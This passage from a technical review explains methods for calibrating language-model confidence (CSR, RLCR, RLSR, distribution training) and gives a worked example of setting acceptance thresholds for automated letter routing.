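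Kadavath and colleagues had more success with base models. They added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, the share of 30 sampled answers that would be right. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864 and calibration was very good. Performance on other tasks was uneven. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, a predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, because it predicted a low chance of success for nearly every question. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108.

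### Rewards for agreement in meaning

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) avoid stated confidence in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* because they found that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidences for responses with the same meaning. Their method, CSR (calibration with semantic reward), is meant to make agreement between sampled answers a good sign of correctness. The model writes eight responses to each question. Each response gets the usual reward for correctness, plus the share of the other seven that agree with it if it is right, or that disagree with it if it is wrong.

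Suppose four responses correctly say Paris, three say Lyon and one says Nice, and both parts of the reward have equal weight. Each Paris response earns 1 for being correct and 0.43 for agreeing with three of the other seven, for a total of 1.43. Each Lyon response earns 0.71 for disagreeing with five of the other seven, and the Nice response earns 1 for disagreeing with all seven. Training therefore favours the right answer and discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer.

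When Yu, Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with only the agreement reward, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can get this reward by giving many different wrong answers. In the full method, the weight of the agreement reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, while the weight for being right stays at 1. On hard questions, a wrong response can therefore receive more reward than a right one. If only one of eight responses is right, it receives 1.0 at the end of training, while a wrong response with a unique answer receives 1.2. This may be one reason why Llama's accuracy on the training task was lower with CSR (27.0%) than with ordinary RLVR (30.8%).

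Yu, Niu and colleagues measure the model's confidence by sampling 16 responses, grouping them by meaning and computing e^(−H), where H is the answer-level entropy. This equals 1 if all the responses agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. The table compares CSR with RLCR and with the instruction-tuned models that training started from, using average results over four sets of factual questions.

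| Model | ECE, start | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, start | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

RLCR lowered ECE in all three models but also lowered their AUROC, so choosing a model by ECE would again favour the one with the worse ranking.

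The loss of AUROC may not come from training, because Yu, Niu and colleagues measured the starting model's confidence from 16 samples and the RLCR model's from one stated number. Ma and colleagues' results separate the effect of training from the effect of the measure. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.609 to 0.753 when both models stated their confidence, but the starting model's token probabilities had already reached 0.796. RLCR seems to teach a model to state its confidence much better, but not well enough to match what a user could already learn from its token probabilities or from repeated samples.

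CSR improved both ECE and AUROC in all three models. Some improvement was likely, because the training reward and the final measure both use agreement between samples. But CSR also did better than both the starting model and RLVR in 23 of 24 comparisons across four other measures. Those four also rely on repeated samples, so the results don't show that a single response's token probabilities became more informative.

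The method also takes a lot of computation, because grouping 16 responses by meaning can require 120 pairwise comparisons by a second model for every question. Yu, Niu and colleagues tried replacing these comparisons with a simple rule based on shared words, both during and after training. Average ECE changed by no more than 0.01, but average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, with the largest losses on questions with full-sentence answers.

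### Rewarding the ranking itself

If the aim is to sort right answers from wrong ones, training can reward the ranking directly. Luo, Wu and colleagues do this with RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which pools 1,536 responses and sorts them by stated confidence. Each response has a weight that increases with its confidence rank, and the reward is that weight if the response is right and its negative if it is wrong. In a pool of five, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so the penalty for a mistake is 11 times as large at the highest confidence as at the lowest.

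They compared RLSR with RLCR in Qwen2.5 7B, using AURC, the average error rate among the most confident answers. On the task the models had trained on, RLCR had the lower ECE (0.05 against 0.24), but RLSR had the better AURC (0.44 against 0.51). On questions that the compared models all got right or all got wrong, RLCR's stated confidence averaged 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, while RLSR's averaged 0.89 and 0.52. RLSR's AURC is better because its stated confidence, though too high as a probability, separates right answers from wrong ones far better.

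### Training on a target distribution

When a request has a known correct distribution, such as a random whole number from 1 to 10, changing the temperature can be the wrong way to match it. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.90 and each of the other nine numbers 0.01, and spreads the last 0.01 over 100,000 unrelated tokens. Raising the temperature to 4.1 makes 7 only three times as likely as each other number, but it also gives the unrelated tokens so much probability that the ten numbers together have just 0.2%. Restricting the choice to the ten numbers would help, but only if someone can list the valid answers in advance. Even with that restriction, no temperature could make 3 more likely than 7.

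Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, train the model's output distribution directly. They prompt the model for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. One version of the method calculates the correct probability of every next token and trains the model to match it. If the valid outputs are 17, 18 and 25, with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 7 with probability 0.40 and 8 with probability 0.60. The other version draws many numbers from the target distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy.

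They tested both versions on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, using 24 types of distribution for training and 12 others for testing. They measured error as the average distance the model's sampled numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. Both versions typically cut this error to between a quarter and a half of its original level. The two versions performed about equally well given the same number of training updates, so the cross-entropy loss was good enough once the training examples had the right spread.

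The effect extended to ordinary language. When models were asked for things such as a random city, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose 10-fold to 100-fold. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration from confidence in facts. A model that learns to draw random numbers correctly may be no better at estimating whether its answer to an exam question is right.

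### Deciding when to accept an answer

Someone who uses a finished model first has to find out whether it returns token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned them to Hu for GPT-4.1 mini but not for GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model. Without them, the user has to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated samples. The steps below are the same for any of these measures.

Suppose a company uses a model to send incoming letters to one of four departments and has 20 letters whose correct department it knows. The model gets 14 right and 6 wrong. The company can accept the model's choice or pass a letter to a clerk. A correctly sent letter scores 1, a letter passed to the clerk scores 0, and a wrongly sent letter scores −3. The table shows the outcome for several confidence thresholds, and the score if a wrongly sent letter counts as −5 instead.

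| Accept if the top probability is at least | Letters accepted | Right | Wrong | Score, mistakes cost 3 | Score, mistakes cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| No threshold | 20 | 14 | 6 | −4 | −16 |

The company should start with the confidence ranking, because no threshold works well if the ranking is poor. The AUROC, which measures how often a right letter has higher confidence than a wrong one, is about 0.89 across the 84 possible pairs, counting letters in the same row of the table as ties. With only 20 letters, the true value could easily be 0.75, but a value near 0.5 is unlikely, so the ranking is worth using.

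If the ranking is poor, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B in Hu's benchmark, the user would do better to choose another model than to look for a better threshold.

The company then picks the threshold with the highest score, which is 0.95 if a mistake loses 3 points and 0.99 if it loses 5. Plaut and colleagues also used only 20 labelled questions to choose thresholds for their chat models. This method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, the company could work out the threshold without labels, because with a 3-point penalty, accepting a letter raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.75. But the model is overconfident, and even a threshold of 0.80 would have given a score of only 1.

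A threshold chosen from so few cases is a rough guide to future errors. If the true error rate above 0.95 were 20%, the company would still have a 23% chance of seeing at most one mistake in 13 letters. Larger tests have the same problem when the threshold leaves few answers. On MedQA, Luo, Wu and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy on 1,272 questions, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. Accuracy on the accepted answers fell from 81.0% to 72.2% with the RLCR model, below the target, and stayed at 78.9% with the RLSR model. But on the new questions, the thresholds accepted only about 38 answers from the RLSR model and 18 from the RLCR model, so one more right answer would have put RLCR above the target.

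The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of accepted letters and adjust the threshold as labels accumulate. It should also recheck the threshold if the mix of letters changes, since a threshold that suits one subject may be too low for another.

Fitting a temperature is worthwhile only if the company needs the probability itself. It might want to show clerks a probability they can take at face value, or mistakes might matter more for some letters than for others, so no single threshold suits them all. With a fixed threshold, a temperature adds almost nothing, because it usually changes the order of the letters only slightly.

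Fitting a reliable temperature also requires more labels than setting a rough threshold. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to every answer on 20 two-option questions. If 14 answers are right, the fitted temperature is 5.4. If chance had changed the number of right answers to 12, the fitted temperature would have been 11.3, and with 16 it would have been 3.3. Hu's fits used about 700 labelled items each, and for five of the six models the temperature varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 between random splits.
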